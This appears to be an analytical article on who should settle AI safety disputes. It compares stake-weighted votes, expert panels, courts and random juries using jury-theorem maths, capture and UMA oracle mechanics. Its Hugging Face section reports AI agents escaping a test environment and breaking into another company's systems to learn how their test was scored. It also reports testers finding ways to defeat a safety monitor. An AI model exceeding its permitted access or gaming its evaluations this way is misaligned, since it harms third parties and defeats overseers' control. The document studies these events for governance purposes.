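# Who should settle disputes about AI safety: stake-weighted votes, expert panels, courts and random juries

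## Disputes over AI safety and the bodies that could settle them

People who build, use and regulate artificial intelligence often disagree about safety in particular cases, such as whether a system is safe enough to use, whether its developer kept an earlier safety commitment, or whether an event counts as a safety incident. Such a disputed claim is a contested AI safety judgment, and the person or body whose verdict settles it is an adjudicator. Votes weighted by money at stake, panels of experts, courts and juries drawn by lot could all fill that role. Two disputes from 2026 involving the American developer OpenAI illustrate what an adjudicator would have to decide.

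### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can carry out long programming tasks on its own. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, which specifies which risks trigger which safeguards. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required at the High level. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the accusation had legal weight because, since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

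The rule in question is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber capability, the listed safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", which covers wide use by the company's own staff. That entry has no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the associated risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass the company's controls could do serious damage "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

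The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. The company said it had intended the safeguards to apply only where High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together, and promised to make this explicit in later versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

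Both readings have some support in the text. OpenAI headed the column "risk-specific" safeguard guidelines, so a reader may fairly carry the condition over from the description of the risk. But OpenAI could easily have written the condition into the requirement and did not. The framework also allows a third reading, because it lists a "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI may use to show that it has made a misaligned model safe. On this reading, the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and OpenAI could meet it by documenting that lack in a formal safeguards report. The choice of reading mattered in practice because, as OpenAI conceded, its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for such a report.

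Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that it did not, based on proxy tests and the opinion of its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for the capability. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

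OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had taken the same precaution with autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards. According to Nolan, the Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

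### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody disputed that this happened. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

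One disagreement was over how serious the event was under OpenAI's own framework. The level above High is "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Calvin and two other policy advocates argued that the July models appeared to qualify. One of them, the Midas Project's founder Tyler Johnston, acknowledged that the phrase about severity left OpenAI room to disagree. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models qualified.

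OpenAI gave a partial answer on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reported preliminary evidence that a different, upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company had paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. It treated the intrusion as a separate development and gave no classification for the models involved. People could also dispute whether such a slowdown amounts to the promised halt, since the promise lapses once the company has specified the safeguards.

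People also disagreed about whether OpenAI was at fault. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test need not stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted by Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta sued in November, alleging that the company had endangered the public and made deceptive promises about safety. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar episodes in their own testing, but only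 in the weeks after the July intrusion. Those disclosures are better evidence that the problem was common than that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

Another question was whether the law should have covered the event, including by requiring that it be reported. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a wider definition in voluntary federal guidance from October, under which a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that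 compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company suffers. Hoefer's example of an event that could count despite little visible damage is an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website when it should have been filling in a practice form.

### Four questions inside one dispute

Each of these disputes contains several disagreements. It helps to separate four questions, because only some of them have a ground truth, meaning a later, independent fact that someone can use to check a verdict.

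| Question | In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute | In the Hugging Face dispute | Is there a ground truth, and when does it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which safeguards were running on internal use of the model? | What did the agents do, and what did staff know? | Yes, usually within days or months, if the records survive |
| What is likely to happen? | Could the model carry out a long attack unaided? | Could a similar failure do far more damage? | Sometimes, when the harm occurs or the forecast period ends |
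| What does a rule mean? | Does High cyber capability alone trigger the safeguards? | What must a model do to count as Critical? | No. A ruling or an amendment settles the matter |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Were the remaining weaknesses small enough for release? | How much training may continue before controls improve? | No |

Questions about what happened are the easiest to check, though early answers can be wrong. According to the first reports, the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Five weeks later two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded from the agents' records that the agents could already produce answers and had mainly been looking for information about how the test was scored. An adjudicator that ruled on motive in July would have got it wrong. The developer usually owns the records in such a case, so how soon the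 truth comes out depends partly on when the developer looks for it and agrees to share it.

Forecasts are harder to check, especially forecasts of rare disasters. Under OpenAI's framework, an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose one panel puts the chance of such an event at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. A year without disaster has a probability of 0.99 on the lower estimate and 0.90 on the higher one, so a quiet year favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If the years are independent and the risk stays constant, it takes more than 30 quiet years for the record to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and AI systems change far too quickly for that. Evidence is also lost when an adjudicator blocks a release, because nobody learns whether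 the release would have caused harm.

Some disputes over AI safety are about what a model can do. One successful demonstration proves that a capability exists, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. In its framework, OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The July intrusion was strong evidence of long-range autonomy in the models that took part, which reportedly operated on their own for days. It did not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

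Disputes over what a rule means have no such later fact to settle them. Old drafts and messages might show what OpenAI's staff intended in 2025, but an adjudicator could reasonably hold a company to what the public could read. New wording in the next version of the framework would govern future models but would not settle the February dispute. An observer can check whether the adjudicator gave reasons and treated similar cases alike.

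The acceptable level of risk is a matter of values, so people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours using earlier models to try to defeat one of its main safety monitors. They found six methods that worked on every sample request they had received. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another such method in about ten hours. OpenAI reported these results, decided that its testers' findings were no reason to delay the launch, and judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" because other layers of defence were in place. A critic could accept all of those numbers and reject the conclusion. Later events would not prove either OpenAI or the critic right, because both reckless and sensible decisions can turn out well or badly.

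In practice, these questions arise together. Calling a model "safe enough" combines a forecast with a view about acceptable risk, and the federal guidance that Hoefer described includes a "near-miss" category, which counts a past event because of what it might foreseeably have led to. An adjudicator with a good record on facts may have no special claim to decide the other questions.

### Who decides now

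Developers make most of these judgments today. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, also has OpenAI determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, and whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

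This arrangement has practical advantages, because the developer has the model, the logs and the specialists, and can act within hours. Companies also sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI applied its High safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex without definite proof that the model needed them, and its August slowdown was costly by its own account. But the developer also bears the cost of every delay, writes the rules, and interprets them when someone complains. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) studied the framework's text as a form of voluntary self-governance and gave their conclusion as the title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. An outside adjudicator would only have to improve on this arrangement.

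### Four possible adjudicators

A stake-weighted vote gives each voter influence in proportion to the tokens, shares or money they hold or lock up. Shareholder meetings and many blockchain-based organisations work this way. If the February dispute were settled like this, holders of some token would vote on whether OpenAI had broken its framework, and the side with more tokens behind it would win. In some designs, voters on the losing side forfeit part of what they locked up.

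Expert panels use expertise-weighted judgment, in which influence depends on credentials or measured past accuracy. Members may have equal votes once selected, or a formula may give more weight to those whose earlier forecasts proved correct. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is such a panel inside a company. Regulators, universities and independent research groups can assemble panels outside the company.

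Courts decide cases brought by parties with the legal right to sue, and they apply existing law to the evidence both sides present. They can force a company to hand over documents and back a verdict with penalties. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, for instance, seeks an order that would make the company change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. A court can act only where some law applies, so it may be unable to enforce a purely voluntary promise.

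An organiser forms a random jury by drawing people by lot from a defined pool, such as the adult residents of a country or the registered users of a service. The jurors usually hear evidence, discuss it and vote, each with equal weight. In a court trial, a judge controls what the jurors hear and instructs them on the law. A jury on AI safety could also sit outside the courts and hear experts as witnesses.

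### Four tests

Accuracy is how closely verdicts match the ground truth. It applies directly to questions about what happened, and to forecasts once the outcome is known. For questions about what a rule means or how much risk is acceptable, researchers can at most measure something weaker, such as how often two separate panels reach the same verdict on the same case.

Capture occurs when a party that would gain from a particular verdict controls or steers the adjudicator. This can happen through bribery, the choice of members, funding, or control over the evidence. Resistance to capture matters a great deal in AI safety disputes because a verdict against a large developer can delay a product on which it has spent enormous sums.

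The participation rate is the share of those entitled or invited to decide who do so, and it depends on how they are counted. If 2 percent of token holders vote and they own 60 percent of the tokens, participation is 2 percent counted by people and 60 percent counted by voting power. For a jury drawn by lot, it is the share of invited people who agree to serve. If those who accept differ from those who decline, the jury may not resemble the pool the organiser drew from.

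An adjudicator is legitimate if people accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the verdict. Legitimacy differs from accuracy, since the public may respect a court that makes mistakes more than a panel with an excellent record. Researchers can measure legitimacy with surveys or by observing whether the losing side complies.

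## How the weight given to each vote affects accuracy

Token holders, expert panels and juries can all settle a dispute by voting, but they differ in how much each person's vote counts. When the question has a correct answer, the weights affect how often the verdict is right, and we can calculate the effect using probability theory.

### Equal votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first result of this kind, now known as his jury theorem. It concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that a simple majority is right is then

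P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth: the more tosses, the more likely it is that most of them come up correct. If p is 60%, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The effect reverses when p is below one half. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

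Real voters differ in ability. Suppose five people vote on whether an AI system can carry out a long cyberattack without human help. One of them is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the other four are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, at least three of the five must be right. If the expert is right, the group needs at least two of the other four, which has a probability of 0.8208. If the expert is wrong, it needs at least three of the four, which has a probability of 0.4752. The group's accuracy is therefore

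0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 = 0.786, or 78.6%.

That is far better than a typical member and clearly worse than the expert.

A stricter voting threshold can make a correct verdict less likely. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) describes a similar group of five in which a two-thirds rule requires four correct votes, and the group is less likely to decide correctly than its weakest member. If the five voters here needed four votes for a verdict, they would reach the right one only 44% of the time, a wrong one 4% of the time, and none the rest of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the AI system when the voters reach no verdict.

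### The best weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out which weights give the most accurate verdict, and Shapley and Grofman also derived them in 1984. Each vote should have a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the voter is right, which are 9 to 1 for the expert and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. When votes are independent, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it supports by this fraction. Adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the votes together make the side with the larger total weight more probable. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, because their vote is no more informative than a coin toss.

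In the example, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.20, and the other four votes have a weight of 0.41 each, or 1.62 in total. If all four voters disagree with the expert, the odds that the expert is right are still 9 to 5.06, a probability of 64%. Under the best weights, the expert therefore decides alone, and the group is right 90% of the time. Six voters like the other four, all disagreeing with the expert, would be needed to outweigh the expert's vote.

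If the group votes by stake and one of the 60% voters holds more than half of the tokens, that voter decides alone and accuracy drops to 60%. If the expert held the majority instead, accuracy would be 90%. In this example, stake-weighted voting with a majority holder is more accurate than equal voting only if the chance that the holder is the expert exceeds 62%, since 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.62 is about 0.786, the accuracy of equal voting.

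The formula also assumes that both answers are equally likely at the outset and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Most people would consider it worse to clear a dangerous system than to delay a safe one. If the first error is ten times as bad, the group should clear the system only when the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. The expert's vote for "safe" gives odds of only 9 to 1, so at least three of the other four voters would also have to vote "safe". The formula can be adjusted for any such ratio once someone has chosen it.

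Another difficulty is that nobody knows each voter's p in advance. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) found that when an organiser estimates p from past cases with known answers, no single rule is best for every possible set of abilities. After only ten cases, a 60% voter has almost a 5% chance of scoring nine or more and looking like the expert. For short records, the paper analysed a more cautious weight, the observed success rate minus one half. With perfectly accurate estimates, that rule would give the expert 0.4 and the other four voters 0.1 each, so the four together could tie with the expert. Weighting experts by their measured accuracy therefore depends on having past cases with known answers.

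Asking people to rate one another is a weaker substitute. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models fallible judges. A judge who is right 60% of the time perceives a 90% accurate expert as 58% accurate and a 60% accurate voter as 52% accurate. The expert still gets more weight than the other four voters combined, but by less than 1%.

### How capture changes the comparison

Giving one person most of the weight also gives a developer one person to win over. Suppose that the system can in fact carry out the attack, so "unsafe" is the right verdict, and that with probability q the expert votes for the developer regardless of the evidence. The expert is then right with probability e = 0.9 × (1 − q). If the other four remain honest, equal voting is right with probability

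0.8208e + 0.4752(1 − e) = 0.4752 + 0.3456e.

Equal voting is better than leaving the matter to the expert when its accuracy exceeds e, which happens when e is below 0.4752/0.6544, or about 0.726. Since e is 0.9 × (1 − q), 1 − q must be below about 0.807, so q must be above about 19%.

| Chance that the expert votes for the developer regardless (q) | Expert alone is right | Equal votes are right |
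|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| 19.3% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 63.1% |

These figures apply only to unsafe systems. When the system is safe, a captured expert gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If half of all disputed systems were safe, and approving an unsafe system were as bad as rejecting a safe one, equal voting would do better than the expert only once q passed about 43%. The 19% threshold is more relevant to someone who mainly worries about a dangerous system being released.

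An adjudicator with a rough estimate of q could do better than either rule by weighting the expert's "unsafe" and "safe" votes differently. A captured expert would never vote "unsafe", because that goes against the developer's interest, so an "unsafe" vote still carries odds of 9 to 1. A "safe" vote is weaker evidence, with odds of about 3.3 to 1 when q is 20%, so four unanimous "unsafe" votes from the others should override it.

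The comparison also assumes that the developer approaches only the expert. Under equal voting, it would have to persuade three people to be sure of the verdict. In a stake-weighted vote, it might not need to persuade anybody, because it could buy the tokens.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their errors are still correlated if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Adding voters who rely on the same source adds no new information. In the Hugging Face case, the first reports gave the wrong motive for the intrusion, so a thousand jurors who relied on them would probably have made the same mistake as one.

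In the five-voter example, suppose the four 60% voters all vote as the same newsletter recommends. They always form a majority, so equal voting is right only 60% of the time. The optimal weights can fail in the same way. Six followers of that newsletter would have a combined weight of 2.43 and would outvote the expert, although they share one opinion that is right 60% of the time. The log-odds formula is correct only for independent votes, and an organiser who applies it to voters with a common source will count the same evidence several times.

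Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. However many voters join, the total cannot rise above 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. In the main test, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas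 independent voters of the same ability would have been right almost always. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli gave the weighting methods the correct answers.

The formula also applies to human experts judging AI safety, but the figure of 0.39 does not, because specialists may be more or less alike than nine language models. There is still reason to expect substantial correlation. Specialists often train in the same few places, use the same benchmarks and, in a case such as GPT-5.3-Codex, depend on one safety report written by the developer. An organiser can reduce the correlation by choosing experts who use different methods or by commissioning separate tests, but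 simply adding more experts does little to help.

Discussion makes votes more alike, but it usually also makes each voter more accurate. If evidence and expert testimony raised the four weaker voters' accuracy from 60% to 75% while their errors stayed independent, equal voting would be right 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than the expert alone. That figure is optimistic, because hearing the same witnesses would make the voters' errors more alike.

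### When stake is a sign of competence

People who defend weighting votes by money argue that those with more at stake have better information or work harder to get it. The best theoretical support comes from betting markets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed bettors who stake whatever fraction of their wealth makes it grow fastest over the long run. The market's forecast is then the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Each result moves money from the less accurate bettors to the more accurate ones in exactly the proportions given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

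Suppose two bettors begin with equal wealth. One always gives an event a 90% chance, and the other always gives it 60%. If the event happens in nine of ten rounds, the first bettor ends up with 91% of their combined money. In this example, ten prompt results are enough to make wealth reflect past accuracy.

Evidence from real markets partly supports the theory. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined bets on the 2024 US election at Kalshi, a regulated exchange. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money and earned the best returns, while people who traded only once did worst. On a standard measure of error, where lower is better, Kalshi and three other betting markets without caps scored between 0.166 and 0.185 on the presidential race, and forecasts built from polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.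 PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Its higher error than the uncapped markets fits the idea that large stakes let informed traders correct the price.

However, this was a single election. Donald Trump won all seven of the closest states, so the markets' success there is much weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be. Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model in small markets on individual House seats, which attracted under $250,000 in total. A market on one technical question about an AI system might well attract as little money.

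Even when results come quickly, wealth is an unreliable guide to a person's skill. Researchers at London Business School and Yale studied 1.7 million accounts on Polymarket, a blockchain betting platform. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, they classed about 3% of users as skilled winners and found that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, adds that 44% of the skilled traders remained skilled on later data. An organiser can also find good forecasters without having them bet. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that polls of forecasters identified the best ones as well as markets did.

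A stake-weighted vote on AI safety would lack most of the conditions that the betting argument depends on. People can inherit tokens, buy them or receive them as early investors without ever making a correct forecast. A bettor can also stake a lot on familiar questions and nothing on the rest, whereas a large token holder has the same voting power on every question. Schuh (2026) concedes that "stake admits keys, not qualifications" in *Accord*, a design for a blockchain arbitration service that draws jurors at random from people who lock up tokens. The design therefore lets organisers require professional credentials as well.

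Stake does not have to match competence exactly for a stake-weighted vote to be accurate. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that weighting votes by competence can lead almost any group of poor voters to the right answer, even if the weights contain some random error. But the mismatch between token holdings and competence is unlikely to be random when a developer's investors or business partners have reason to buy tokens.

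A stronger argument for weighting votes by stake is that larger holders put more effort into informing themselves, but this does not justify the weighting. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) models token holders who estimate a product's quality and whose tokens gain value when the group's estimate is accurate. In the model, larger holders work harder to inform themselves, but they would work just as hard under equal weights because their reward comes from owning the tokens. Equal weights generally give better estimates unless every voter is sophisticated enough to compensate for the weighting. The model concerns numerical estimates, so it applies only loosely to a yes-or-no verdict.

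Paying voters directly is also a problem because a blockchain program usually cannot check who was right. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models representatives who care only about their pay, which depends on their effort and on which side wins. As a fixed budget is split among more representatives who all put in equal effort, it pays for less study by each, and the group's advantage over simply picking the likelier answer in advance shrinks towards zero. Spending the budget on a few well-informed voters remains a possible remedy.

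Stake-weighted voting works worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose two bettors of equal wealth hold the 1% and 10% estimates of annual disaster risk from the earlier example. After ten quiet years, the one with the lower estimate has 72% of the money. But if the true risk were 10% a year, ten quiet years would still occur 35% of the time. In that case, influence would have shifted for a decade toward the bettor who was wrong, and would shift back only after a disaster.

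### Questions without a right answer

All of these calculations need a value for p, and a question about acceptable risk may not have one. If all five voters agree that a system has a 2% chance of causing serious damage, and only the expert would release it, neither the expert's 90% record on what systems can do nor a large stake is a reason to give that vote extra weight.

Philosophers disagree about whether value judgments can be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only a standard that exists before the vote and does not depend on it, not an eternal moral truth. The theorems can't help voters choose the limit, but if a law had already set it at 1%, voters could be right or wrong about whether the system met it, and the weights would matter again.

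## How a stake-weighted vote reaches a verdict

UMA is an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with information about the outside world. Its token holders vote on disputed bets from Polymarket. Its designers call it "optimistic" because it treats an answer as correct unless someone challenges it. According to UMA, 99.8% of requests never reach a vote.

### From the question to the payout

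Polymarket sells tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and others that pay $1 if it does not. The losing tokens pay nothing. Polymarket publishes rules for every question that name the source of evidence, the end date and how unusual cases will be treated. It can clarify the rules after trading starts, provided the question's basic intent stays the same. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,549 such clarifications in a set of about 185,000 questions.

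Once the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an answer, but UMA describes a whitelist of approved proposers. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, can extend this window for proposals that its automated review flags, such as those on geopolitics. If nobody disputes the answer, it stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

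The first dispute cancels the proposal and restarts the process, so that one careless proposer cannot force a vote. Only a second dispute sends the question to the token holders. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes in 159,447 proposals, about 1%.

Before the vote, anyone can present evidence on UMA's public chat server for 24 to 48 hours. Only people who have staked (locked up) UMA tokens can vote, and each staked token counts equally. Voters can answer yes, no, "too early" or 50-50. In the first 24 hours of voting, each voter submits a code computed from their vote and a secret number, so voters cannot copy one another's ballots during this stage. In the next 24 hours, they reveal the vote and the number, and anyone can check that these match the code.

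An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it. Votes must also total at least five million tokens, according to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of the voting system. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to another round. After a set number of failed rounds, the system can delete the question without a verdict. The limit was four failed rounds when UMA launched this version in 2023, and five according to *Increase SPAT to 65%*, the 2025 proposal that raised the required share of staked tokens from 50%.

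Stakers who vote for a losing answer, or do not vote, forfeit 0.1% of their stake, and those who voted for the winning answer share the forfeited tokens. Someone with 1,000 tokens would lose one token by voting for a losing answer. If holders of 90% of the stake chose the winning answer, that person would gain only 0.11 tokens by voting with them. Most of a voter's income comes from newly issued tokens, which UMA distributes to all stakers however they vote.

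According to Polymarket, the winner of the dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's. The blockchain program then lets holders exchange each winning outcome token for $1. An undisputed question takes about two hours from proposal to payout, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

### The designers' case

Two of the method's main attractions are speed and open entry. Few courts or expert panels could decide a contested question within a week. UMA's *FAQs* set no minimum stake for voting, so a critic of an AI company could buy tokens and vote without an invitation.

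UMA's proposers and disputers can also lose their bonds if they are wrong, and its voters can lose some of their stake, whereas a panel member or juror usually loses no money by reaching a wrong verdict in good faith. UMA's designers argue that its incentives make honesty the most profitable strategy.

Finally, nobody appoints the voters, so a developer that wanted a friendly verdict would have no minister or university president to lobby over who votes. UMA still has some appointed authority, however. Risk Labs decides when an extended challenge window closes, someone maintains the whitelist, and an emergency procedure allows proposals to bypass the normal vote.

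### Why voters would tell the truth

A blockchain program cannot look up the right answer, so it can only reward people for agreeing with one another. In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to make this work. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied focal points, the answers each voter expects the others to choose when they cannot confer.

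In Buterin's example, two prisoners in separate rooms will go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people choose 100,000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. Buterin argued that truth stands out in the same way. Investigators who question suspects separately rely on this, since honest accounts are more likely to match than invented ones.

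His original version asked for a number, such as the price of Ethereum's currency in dollars, and rewarded everyone whose answer fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For a question with fixed answers, Schuh gives the basic payoff as

payoff = +δh for a vote with the majority, and −δh otherwise,

where h is the number of tokens the voter holds and δ is the fraction at risk. UMA's rule is a variant in which the gain is usually smaller than the loss.

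This formula has no term for which answer is correct. Suppose a voter with 1,000 tokens is 80% sure that the right answer is yes but sees only a 30% chance that yes will win. If δ is 0.1%, the expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 tokens for voting yes and +0.4 for voting no, so the voter does better by voting no. This conflict rarely arises on a plain question, such as who won an election, because a voter who has seen the public result expects everyone else to have seen it.

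When a question is vague, voters have to guess how others will read it. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, compare such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest, a newspaper competition that readers win by picking the faces other readers will pick. They add that voters may be afraid to vote for the right answer if large holders visibly back a wrong one early on.

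Repeated rounds can produce agreement without producing better answers. *Increase SPAT to 65%* reports that 14 votes failed in their first round over a year, with the leading answer averaging 45%. Thirteen passed in the second round, with an average of 77%. The proposal treats this as progress towards a stronger consensus. Some voters may have found better evidence, but all of them had seen the first-round result and could tell which side was likely to win.

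UMA makes an exception for matters of opinion. Token holders who vote against the majority on changes to UMA's own rules are not penalized, so that they can express their own views. The same reasoning applies to disputes over how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, because a penalty for dissent would discourage people from reporting the judgment that the vote is meant to collect.

### What it costs to corrupt the vote

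An attacker with enough tokens can control the vote without guessing what others will do. According to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the basic condition for security is that the stake needed to control a vote must be worth at least as much as the gain from a wrong verdict. This assumes that a dishonest voter can lose the whole stake. In UMA, a successful attacker pays no penalty, because the majority answer counts as correct and the honest minority forfeits tokens.

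UMA relies on the market to punish the attacker. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and the designers expect the price to collapse in that time if the vote is visibly corrupt. An attack then loses money only if

0.65 × S × P × d > G,

where S is the number of staked tokens, P is their price, d is the fraction of their value that disappears before the attacker can sell, and G is the gain from the false verdict.

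In mid-2026, Lee's *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* reported that UMA was issuing 4,102,488 tokens a year to stakers, a return of 20.7%. These figures imply about 19.8 million staked tokens, roughly a fifth of those in circulation. CoinMarketCap listed the token at $0.2051 on 4 December 2026. If the amount staked has not changed much, all the stake behind UMA's verdicts is worth about $4.1 million.

| What the attacker does | Tokens needed | Value at the December price |
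|---|---|---|
| Wins over holders of 65% of the existing stake | 12.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Buys and stakes new tokens while all existing stakers vote honestly | 36.8 million | $7.5 million |
| Blocks any verdict when turnout is 92% | 5.4 million | $1.1 million |

The second figure is higher because the attacker needs 65% of the total, and new tokens increase that total. It is still too low, because buying 40% of the tokens in circulation would drive up the price.

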